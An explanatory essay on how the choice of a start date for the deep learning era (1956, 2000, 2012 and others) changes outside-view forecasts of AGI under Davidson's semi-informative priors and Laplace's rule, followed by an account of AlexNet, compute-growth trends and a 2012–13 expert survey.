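# Choosing 2012, 2017 or 2020 as the start of the deep learning regime in forecasts of AGI

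## How a start date enters a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly AI that can do the whole range of human mental work. Most forecasts of its arrival are based on evidence about AI systems, such as what the best ones can do now, how fast they are improving, and how much more computing power AGI might take. Another kind of forecast uses far less information. It estimates a probability from how long people have been trying, the fact that they have not yet succeeded, and a rough idea of how long ambitious research tends to take.

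A forecast like that needs a date from which to start counting the effort to build AGI. Most accounts date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. A much later start can also be defended, because the methods behind today's systems are recent. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, dates from 2012. The transformer, the network design underneath today's language models, dates from 2017. The language model GPT-3 and the "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size and training, both date from 2020.

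The start date can change a forecast of AGI a great deal. Suppose 2026 ends without AGI, and two people who agree on all the facts about AI use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2040. One starts counting at the end of 1956, finds seventy failed years, and gets 16%. The other starts at the end of 2020, finds six failed years, and gets 67%.

### What the forecast leaves out

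*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), works out this kind of forecast in detail. It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. A collection of narrow systems that together covered all the tasks would count, but a system that matched people at ten times their wages would be too expensive to qualify.

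Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one bulletin a year, giving the number of AI researchers, the amount of computation they used, and whether AGI exists yet. The probability that this person should give to AGI by some later year is a prior, meaning a probability someone holds before counting a given piece of evidence. Here that evidence is everything about how AI systems work and what they have achieved. The prior is also an outside view, a term Davidson takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. This means it is a forecast from similar past cases and elapsed effort, with no judgement of how close current systems are. Davidson excludes even the modest thought that today's systems are plainly more than a couple of years short of AGI. He expects readers to consider such evidence afterwards and raise or lower the probability.

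A trial is one unit of effort that could have produced AGI, such as a calendar year. A regime is a period in which the chance of success per trial is constant but unknown. Its start date, which Davidson calls the "regime start-time", is the date before which failure to build AGI is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise and that, before the first day, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Updating on N sunrises then gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next one, which is 1/2 before any sunrises, 2/3 after one and 3/4 after two. Dividing sunrises by days would instead give N/N, or certainty, which is unreasonable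 after only two days.

A simpler method gives the same numbers. It adds two imaginary days before the first real one, one with a sunrise and one without, and then takes the fraction of all days that had a sunrise. The imaginary days are called "virtual observations", an idea Davidson traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

For AGI, all 64 years from the end of 1956 to the end of 2020 were failures. Adding the two virtual observations makes 66 observations with one (virtual) success, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, Davidson combines sixteen of these yearly chances to get a 20% probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

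The rule is too optimistic at the start of the count. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of effort and a 91% chance within ten years. Highly ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, and people knew this in 1956. A forecast that starts out so optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 years without success. The result also depends on the unit of time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%.

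### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the machinery and makes four of its settings explicit, so that a forecaster has to choose them.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2. Davidson's best guess for a calendar year is 1/300, inside a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He gets there by looking at four sorts of comparable case: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, technologies that transformed work and society, other high-impact technologies now under development, and famous mathematical conjectures. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. (Readers who start with Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a helpful illustrated guide, should know that it gives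 this input as 4%. That is Davidson's forecast for 2036 when he counts in years; the input is 1/300.)

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). Suppose the estimate starts at 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With 1 virtual success it falls to 1/150, and with 10 it falls only to 1/105. With 0.1 it falls to 1/600, which looks like an overreaction, since fifty failures were not very surprising. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

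Besides calendar years, Davidson tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single system. Both quantities have been growing quickly, so each coming year contains more trials under these definitions.

The last input is the start date, which affects the expression 1/(N + n/v) only through n, the number of failures counted.

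### The formula

With one virtual success, the forecast reduces to a single fraction. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual failures is h = N − 1. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means one virtual success and 299 virtual failures.

After n real failures there are h + n failures in all and one success. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

1 / (h + n + 1)

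and the chance that it fails is

(h + n) / (h + n + 1).

If it does fail, there is one more failure on the books, so the chance that the following trial fails as well is (h + n + 1)/(h + n + 2). This goes on up to the last of the m trials in question, where the chance of failure is (h + n + m − 1)/(h + n + m). Each of these chances already assumes that all the earlier trials failed, so multiplying them gives the chance that all m fail. Nearly everything cancels, since the bottom of each fraction is the top of the next one. What remains is the first top over the last bottom:

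chance of no AGI in the next m trials = (h + n) / (h + n + m).

Subtracting from 1 gives the result:

chance of AGI in the next m trials = m / (h + n + m).

The formula reproduces Davidson's published figures. At the end of 2020, with a start date of 1956, n is 64. For a forecast to the end of 2036, m is 16, and h is 299. The formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 16/179, or about 9%, and Laplace's rule (h = 1) gives 16/81, or about 20%.

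In the formula, h is the prior median, the number of trials within which success seemed 50% likely at the outset. With n = 0, the chance of success within the first h trials is h/(h + h), or one half. Laplace's rule amounts to a median of one trial, however long a trial is, so switching from years to months changes its forecasts. By contrast, a forecaster whose median is 299 years would write it as 3,588 months. Then h, n and m all grow twelvefold, so the fraction stays the same.

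Each year without AGI lowers m by one and raises n by one, so the denominator stays the same. At the end of 2020, Davidson's inputs gave a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036. If 2026 ends without AGI, they will give 10/379, or 2.6%, only because fewer years remain until 2036.

### Has AGI already arrived?

All of this assumes that n counts only failures, which some people disputed in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. He did not define AGI, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out.

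Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that a system has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup adapted to it and 62.7% on the standard one. The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the test, declined to call this AGI because the puzzles, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that position, and also that Astra scored 41.4% on a benchmark of automating multi-step workflows. That score is hard to reconcile with Davidson's definition of AGI, which requires being able to do "virtually any cognitive task", so 2026 still belongs among the failures, at least so far. Anyone who thinks AGI has already arrived no longer needs a start date to forecast it.

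### Two things "a new regime" can mean

People who say that deep learning opened a new regime may have either of two claims in mind, and they often slide between them.

One claim is that the old failures no longer count, because the hand-written programs of the 1970s were never going to become AGI, however hard AGI is to build with neural networks. On this view, their failure is no evidence about neural networks. Davidson allows for this sort of reasoning. He writes that if the field had no chance at all in its first ten years, the count can start in 1966. Starting later makes n smaller in the formula.

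The other claim is that a year of work now has a better chance of success than a year of work in 1975 did, because the methods are better. This corresponds to a smaller h in the formula.

The claim that failures to build AGI before deep learning are not evidence about deep learning's chances is separate from the claim that those chances are higher each year than they were before. Neither follows from the other, though it is easy to believe both. Someone who tries seventy keys from one ring and then picks up a different ring has learned nothing about the new ring from the failures. It doesn't follow that the new ring has fewer keys, which would make each one more likely to open the lock.

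Moving the start date only removes old failures from the count, and with Davidson's central input of h = 299, this changes the forecast little. Looking ahead from the end of 2026, counting from 1956 gives a 1/370 chance of AGI in 2027 and a 3.7% chance by 2040. Counting from 2020 removes 64 of the 70 failures and raises these chances to 1/306 and 4.4%. Lowering h to 99, the optimistic end of Davidson's range, has a considerably larger effect, raising the chance by 2040 to 7.7% even when counting from 1956. Making both changes raises it to 12%.

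The two forecasters at the beginning were so far apart because Laplace's rule sets h at 1, which makes the denominator almost entirely failures, apart from m. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller's initial estimate of the chance of rain on a given day was 1/2, it drops to 1/12. If it was 1/50, it drops only to 1/60, because ten dry days are not very surprising to someone who expected a dry country. Similarly, someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be very surprised by seventy years without it, so leaving those years out changes their forecast little.

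The formula depends on h and n only through their sum, so different assumptions can produce the same forecast. Davidson compares an observer who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures with one who starts at 1/20 and has seen none. Both now give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success, and their forecasts will continue to match, reaching 1/30 after ten more failures. In the same way, dropping the 64 failures from 1957 to 2020 has exactly the same effect as keeping them and lowering h from 299 to 235. A forecaster can therefore choose a later start date out of optimism about the new methods, or lower h because earlier attempts seem uninformative, and readers cannot tell which from the final number. The two choices have to be justified separately, the later date by reasons to think that earlier attempts were uninformative and the lower h by reasons to think that the current approach is likelier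 to work.

Choosing a later start date also weakens one of Davidson's defences. He concedes that a constant chance of success per trial is unrealistic, since AGI may need many steps in sequence and the first few years of a project would then have almost no chance of success. He replies that models with such steps, once he matches them to the simple one over the first hundred years, agree with it to within a factor of two after a few decades of effort. By 2026, a regime that began in 1956 has had those decades, but one that began in 2020 has had only six years. A forecaster who starts the count in 2020 therefore needs some reason to think that the early steps were already done by then. That is plausible, but it depends on how far the field had come, which is the kind of evidence forecasters set aside when they take an outside view.

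There is also a limit to how much a later start date can raise the forecast. At most it reduces n to zero, and with h at 299 the chance for the coming year is then 1/300. Someone who believes the chance for 2027 is about one in twenty needs an h of 19 or less, whether they start from 1956 or 2020.

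## 1956 and 2000: the start dates in Davidson's report

Davidson starts most of his counts in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, because AGI was one of the field's central aims from the beginning. The workshop's organisers proposed to work from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence.

The date also fits the way he estimates the first-trial probability. The comparison he trusts most is with other scientific fields in which people tried to build something ambitious. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Completion times are measured from when people start trying, so a forecaster who applies one to AI should count from the same point. A weakness, which Davidson acknowledges in a footnote, is that AI in 1956 was arguably not yet a serious field on a par with physics. It was a small offshoot of computer science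 and might have turned out to be a fad.

### Brain-scale computing as a starting point

The later date, 2000, is roughly when $1 billion could first have bought hardware capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, gave that speed as his median estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain on cognitive tasks. If AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain, almost nobody could have afforded to run it before 2000, however good their programs were. Failures before that year would then be very weak evidence about later chances of success, which is what a start date requires.

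The start date depends heavily on both the estimate of the brain's computation and the budget. By Davidson's figures, the price of computing fell by a factor of 10^11 between 1956 and 2020, or about a factor of ten every six years. At that average pace, raising the brain estimate to 10^16 FLOP per second would move the date to about 2006, and raising it to 10^17 would move it to about 2012, the year of AlexNet. Cutting the budget from $1 billion to $10 million would also move it to about 2012. These years are rough because prices didn't fall evenly, but a forecaster using this hardware criterion still has a lot of discretion over the start date.

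### How much the date changes the forecast

The table gives Davidson's probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036, looking ahead from the end of 2020 and counting in calendar years.

| First-trial probability | From 5000 BC | From 1650 | From 1945 | From 1956 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
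| 1/1000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failed years from the denominator of m/(h + n + m). With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the denominator is 1,079, so removing 44 changes the result little. At 1/100 it is 179, and the 44 years make up about a quarter of it. Under Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2, it is 81, and they make up more than half. This is why start dates between 1800 and 2000 give anything from 7% to 43% under Laplace's rule.

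All these comparisons change the start date but keep the first-trial probability fixed, which is convenient but not obviously right. The 1/300 comes largely from how long fields take to succeed after they are founded. By 2000, AI had 44 years of groundwork, so a calculation that starts then should perhaps use a higher first-trial probability, though the comparison cases don't show how much higher.

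### Dates before 1956

Davidson tries three earlier start dates. One is 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and starting there changes almost nothing. Another is around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The case for the third, 5000 BC, is that people have always tried to automate their work, and AGI would automate all of it.

Starting in 5000 BC lowers the forecast to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson considers this misleading because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as just as good a chance to build AGI as 2019. He therefore weights each year, scaling the weights so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each. He tries three kinds of weight: world population, growth in the world economy, and growth in French GDP per head, which stands in for technological progress at the frontier.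 He chose France because it has usable data and was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 trials, respectively. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast falls from 4.2% to about 3%. Even with Laplace's 1/2, it is between 5% and 7%.

The same method could help with the later dates. A start date gives every earlier year a weight of zero and every later year a weight of one, and few people who favour a late date can believe the split is that sharp. Someone who thinks the years from 1957 to 2000 were half as informative as the years since can count them as 22 failures instead of 44. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 10%, between the 8.9% and 12% in the table.

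### Counting researchers instead of years

The start date matters more when a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Davidson assumes that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, counting researcher-years would give the same forecast as counting years. He thinks AI research grew faster, by about 11% a year in his central case and 16% in his high-end case.

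At 16% growth, each calendar year counts as about three and a half ordinary years of trials. The 64 years since 1956 then count as roughly 226 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 add 56 more trials. With h at 99, this gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in 2000 cuts the failed trials to about 71 and raises the chance to 25%. In the central case, the same change raises the chance only from 8% to 10%.

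Davidson still keeps 8% as his central figure for this kind of trial. The late start date would raise it, but using half a virtual success instead of one would lower it to about 6%, because failures would then count for more. He takes both possibilities seriously and treats them as cancelling out. A reader who finds the late date more convincing than the smaller number of virtual successes should arrive at a figure above 8%.

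### A start date measured in computation

Davidson's other late start date is when someone first develops a system using an amount of computation he calls "brain debugging compute". He uses this date when a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single system. He reasons that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find the bugs. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second the total is about 10^21 FLOP. On this hypothesis, nobody could have built AGI with less computation.

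Davidson combines this threshold with a cautious guess that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a single system uses 10^41 FLOP. That figure is another colleague's estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. The prior median h is therefore 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 used about 300 times the threshold, so n was about 2.5 in 2020. Davidson conservatively assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million and that computing would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020. That makes m about 3.3 and gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, which matches his published figure.

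The forecast depends heavily on the start date here. The count could start earlier, from the amount of computation one dollar bought in 1956, which is the starting point for Davidson's other compute models. The largest run by 2020 used nearly 18 orders of magnitude more computation than that. Keeping h at 20 and counting all of that growth as failure would lower the forecast from 13% to about 8%.

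Davidson doesn't say when a training run first passed 10^21 FLOP, but we can roughly estimate the year from his figures. Spending on the largest runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that pace, the 300-fold rise from 10^21 FLOP to GPT-3 would take about five years, which puts the crossing around 2015. Growth was uneven and computing was getting cheaper, so this estimate could be off by a year or two either way. It agrees reasonably well with the rise of very large training runs in late 2015. The threshold, which Davidson derived from the brain without reference to neural networks, therefore falls inside the deep learning era.

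### The weight on late dates

Davidson averages several models in each overall forecast, and the weight he gives to late start dates varies widely. His low-end estimate, a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, uses only 1956. For his central estimate of 8%, the summary puts 85% of the weight on 1956 and 15% on 2000, but his detailed inputs put that 15% on the 10^21 FLOP threshold and nothing on 2000. For his high-end estimate of 18%, the summary puts 80% on late dates. The detailed inputs put 50% on 2000, 20% on the threshold, 20% on 1956 and 10% on AGI being impossible, so the 80% seems to include that last 10%.

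Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, remarks that less than ideal mathematical papers scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to dig for them. The weights on late dates are a fair example. The gap between 8% and 18% can't be attributed to the date alone, because the high-end estimate also raises the first-trial probability to 1/100 and assumes a $100 billion training run.

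A late start date also reduces how much weight optimistic models lose. When a forecaster averages several models, those that assigned a high probability to AGI by now should lose weight. In Davidson's example, a forecaster initially puts 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on a researcher-year model with 21% annual growth. If the count starts in 1956, the failures up to 2020 raise the 20% to 33%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.3%. If it starts in 2000, the 20% rises only to 25%, and the combined chance is 12%.

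### The dispute over Laplace's rule

When trials are measured in calendar years, the start date has little effect on Davidson's estimates because his first-trial probabilities are low. The forecaster Nuño Sempere questioned whether they need to be low. He pointed out that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, Laplace's rule counted from 1956 gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, close to Davidson's 8% and within his range of 1% to 18%. By then it hardly matters whether a trial is a year or a day. Sempere also noted how hopeful people were in 1956, when the Dartmouth organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months. He suspected that Davidson was counting the failures twice. People know AGI is highly ambitious because 65 years of work haven't produced it, so lowering the first-trial probability for that reason and then lowering the estimate again for the 65 years uses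 the same evidence twice.

Davidson replied that the 8% assumes only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, his figure becomes about 4%, which is no longer close to Laplace's 10%. He agreed that the optimism at Dartmouth is some reason for a higher first-trial probability, but not for one as high as 50%. Even among the best examples he could find of fast, dramatic progress, the average wait was more than fifty years. On double counting, he argued that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour, but he conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too conservative.

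Davidson also made an argument from averaging models. If someone in 1956 had put 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule, the rule would have predicted so poorly by 2020 that the weight on impossibility would be above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be under 2%. Replacing Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 with a less optimistic 1/100 would raise that chance to 6.3%.

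Davidson seems to have the better argument here, and a late start date strengthens it. Laplace's rule looks tolerable in Sempere's example only because more than seventy failures have lowered its estimate. Counted from 2000, the rule gave a 43% chance of AGI by 2036, whereas a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 4.8%. The averaging argument still applies with a very recent start date. Starting at the end of 2020, the rule gives an 86% chance of AGI within six years. Under the rule, someone who started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible should raise it to 64% if 2026 ends without AGI.

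### What the reviewers said

Four academics reviewed the report, including Robin Hanson and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. Davidson refers to his reply to Hájek and Strasser when he discusses the objection that the chance of success can't be constant if AGI takes many steps. He admits that starting the count later, in 1966 for example, doesn't fully answer the objection, because the chance would have climbed slowly after that year rather than jumped to its full value.

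The fourth reviewer, the computer scientist Joe Halpern, noted the choice of 1956 without objecting to it. He would have preferred a set of priors, each with its own degree of confidence, to a single probability, and he thought the report gave too little attention to how the inputs change over time. He wrote that if AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, the parameters have to be recalculated after each one. Choosing a new start date is a crude way to recalculate them, and it requires deciding which events were such breakthroughs.

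## 2012: AlexNet

In September 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a margin that surprised the field. A neural network is a program made of many simple units (neurons) whose connections have adjustable strengths (weights), and it learns by changing those weights. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built this one and named it SuperVision, but most people now call it AlexNet. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) notes that the deep learning revolution is often dated from AlexNet's win, but argues for a slightly earlier year.

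### The network and the contest

The contest drew its pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs that paid workers had labelled by hand. Each entry learned from about 1.2 million of them, sorted into 1,000 categories, and then labelled 150,000 new ones. Entries are usually scored by their top-5 error rate, the share of test pictures for which the right label is not among the system's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

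Both figures come from averaging several models. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the winning entry combined seven networks, two of which had also trained on the wider ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 18.2%, so most of the lead came from the method rather than the averaging.

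AlexNet has eight layers and 60 million weights. The first five layers are convolutional, so each one slides a set of small filters across the whole picture. A filter that has learned to respond to an edge in one corner therefore responds to the same edge anywhere else. The first layer's filters cover patches of 11 by 11 pixels, and later layers combine their outputs into larger patterns. The last three layers combine the results from the whole picture and produce a probability for each category.

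AlexNet learned the patterns through training, without a programmer choosing them. During training, the network predicts a label, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly. AlexNet went through the training pictures about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games that are also good at the arithmetic neural networks need. The network was too big for the memory of one GPU, so its designers split it across two.

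Most of AlexNet's techniques were old. Several groups had found in the 1980s that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer, and Yann LeCun's group had a convolutional network reading handwritten digits by 1990. But networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many researchers gave up on them. The prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes this to a shortage of labelled data and computing power. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009, supplied the data, and GPUs the computing power. AlexNet also used some newer techniques. A simpler rule for how neurons respond made a small test network learn six times faster, and "dropout", which switches off half the neurons in some layers at random during training, made the network less likely to memorise its examples.

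### The case for starting the count here

Before AlexNet, most vision researchers thought they had to design vision systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. The runner-up in 2012 still relied on hand-designed features. According to the prologue to the AlexNet paper's reprint, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two of AlexNet's win, the field had switched to deep networks, and by 2015 error rates had fallen by a further factor of three.

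Deep learning was also replacing the different hand-built methods used in other fields with one general method. Speech recognition was changing at about the same time, and by 2012 researchers from four leading speech laboratories had published a shared view that deep learning would bring major advances. Language took longer, but by 2016 Google had built a neural system for translation.

This matters for AGI forecasts because Davidson's definition requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task. Building AGI is an enormous number of separate projects if people have to hand-design a solution to every task, but it might be a single project if one learning procedure works on most tasks given enough examples and computation. In that case, decades of failure with hand-written programs are weak evidence of how long AGI will take.

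However, a forecaster who starts in 2012 sets aside earlier neural networks as well as hand-written programs. Frank Rosenblatt published his work on the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, so by 2012 people had been trying neural networks on and off for more than fifty years. To discard those failures too, the forecaster has to say that the earlier networks could not have succeeded, and the obvious reason is that they had too little data and computing power.

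A lack of computing power is a good reason to discount the failures of 1990, but it also applies to those of 2013. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the 10^21 FLOP that Davidson's brain-based threshold requires. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and they thought their network was still many orders of magnitude short of the part of the human visual system that recognises objects. A forecaster who discounts earlier failures for this reason needs to say how much computing power is enough, which can't be inferred from AlexNet's success at labelling photographs.

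### Faster growth in training compute

The other argument for a date around 2012 is that training compute, the number of operations used to train a system, began to grow much faster. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, most of which had many citations or historical importance, and estimated the training compute of each. They found that it doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, roughly in line with improvements in computer chips, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Over a decade, the slower rate multiplies compute by about fifty and the faster one by about a million. (The earlier rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months, and the paper also rounds it to 20 months in one place and 18 in another.)

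The data show that growth sped up but not exactly when. Sevilla and colleagues write that it is unclear when the deep learning era starts, and they see no noticeable jump at the boundary. They fitted the trends twice:

| Boundary | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 2012 | 19.6 months | 5.7 months |

The two fits could hardly have differed much, because changing the boundary moves only seven of the 117 systems to the other side. The data also include only 19 systems from before 2010, spread over nearly six decades.

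OpenAI's analysis gave a much faster rate, with the compute in the largest training runs doubling every 3.4 months since 2012 and rising more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. The original analysis covered only 15 systems, the earliest of which was AlexNet, so it couldn't have shown whether growth sped up in 2012 or before. In 2019 OpenAI added results going back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. That supports a division into two periods, but it doesn't favour 2012 over 2010 as the start of the second.

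Most of the gap between the doubling times of 3.4 months and nearly six months comes from the years covered and the systems included. Between AlexNet and the end of 2017, the larger dataset gives 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI's line was steeper because of a few very expensive company projects, which began using much more compute than the rest in late 2015. They are not confident that these projects form a separate trend. If the 3.4-month trend had continued, the largest run of 2020 would have used several hundred times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3, the largest run that year, used only about 1.5 times as much.

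Faster growth in computation has a less obvious bearing on the start date, because a forecaster who measures trials in computation has already counted it. Among record-setting systems, the doubling time fell from about 20 months before 2009 to about seven months between 2009 and 2016. If each 1% increase in computation is one trial, the number of trials per year rose from about 42 to about 116. A forecaster who counts trials this way and also moves the start date to 2012 because compute began growing faster then is counting the same growth twice.

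For a forecaster who counts in calendar years, the faster growth is a reason to lower h or give earlier years less weight, but the earlier failures are still relevant.

### Was 2012 really the beginning?

AlexNet classified photographs into 1,000 categories. Nobody involved was trying to build a general intelligence with it, and the most ambitious plan in the paper was to train larger networks on video. Davidson starts counting in 1956 because that is when people began trying to build AGI. By that criterion, AlexNet is not a reason to start in 2012 instead.

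A defender of 2012 can reply that a start date only has to mark when failures become informative, and that this could be the year people first had a method that might scale to AGI. But counting from the end of 2012 treats 2013 as a full trial, with the same chance of producing AGI as any later year, even though researchers were then mostly using the method for narrow tasks such as labelling images and transcribing speech. The objection supports a later start date at least as well as it supports going back to 1956.

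Even as the beginning of deep learning, 2012 has several rivals. In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues take the features that people associate with AlexNet and look for each of them in earlier work:

- **2006:** Researchers were already training convolutional networks on GPUs. In the same year, Hinton's laboratory published a way around the difficulty of training deep networks.
- **2009:** Rajat Raina and colleagues used GPUs to train a network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had. Hinton and two speech researchers, Li Deng and Dong Yu, held a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition.
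- **2010:** Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained networks with up to nine hidden layers. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat every competing method on a language task based on the Wall Street Journal.
- **2011:** Cireşan's group used GPU-trained networks to make substantial improvements on the best results in recognising handwritten digits. The group's networks then beat every entry using traditional techniques in a contest to recognise traffic signs, again before AlexNet.

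Sevilla and colleagues choose 2010 as the best-fitting start date because by then researchers commonly trained large models on GPUs, a few deep networks were highly competitive, and speech recognition was starting to switch to them. The first reason is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier description of GPU use in machine learning as uncommon before 2012, though the two accounts may partly differ over what counts as common.

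Unlike the earlier systems, AlexNet won on a hard, realistic task in front of researchers who had mostly dismissed neural networks, and they changed their methods as a result. That makes 2012 a good date for the change in researchers' opinion. But whether a method could lead to AGI depends on the method and the resources behind it, and those had been improving for years. Starting in 2006 instead of 2012 adds only six failed years, which makes little difference to a forecast if h is in the hundreds.

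### What people could see at the time

The results got attention quickly. Markoff's *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012) quoted LeCun as saying that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed". The article ran on the front page of the New York Times that November, according to *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (IPAM, 2012). Deep learning already had a community around it, as IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, had held a summer school on the subject that year with LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng among its organisers. The University of Toronto's *Scientists see promise in deep-learning programs* (2012) pointed to gains in vision, speech recognition and drug discovery. Steed's *Recent Developments in Deep Learning* (2012), written for the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, discussed software for "seeing, listening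 and thinking" and mentioned Siri, self-driving cars and factory machines.

So informed people could see in 2012 that something important had happened in pattern recognition. Whether they thought it had changed the prospects for AGI is another matter, and by luck there is a survey from just those months. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a somewhat lower bar than Davidson's definition of AGI. The median answers were:

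| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

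People from the AGI conferences, who were already committed to pursuing general intelligence, sent 42% of the replies and strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. The median among the most-cited authors was 2050, the same as in a smaller survey that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg carried out at a conference in 2011, before AlexNet. The samples differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign here that experts had suddenly brought their forecasts forward.

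Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of artificial neural networks with 39.6%. Faster hardware got 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Many respondents thus saw promise in the ingredients of AlexNet, but 32.5% chose methods that were still completely unknown. The approaches respondents chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they predicted.

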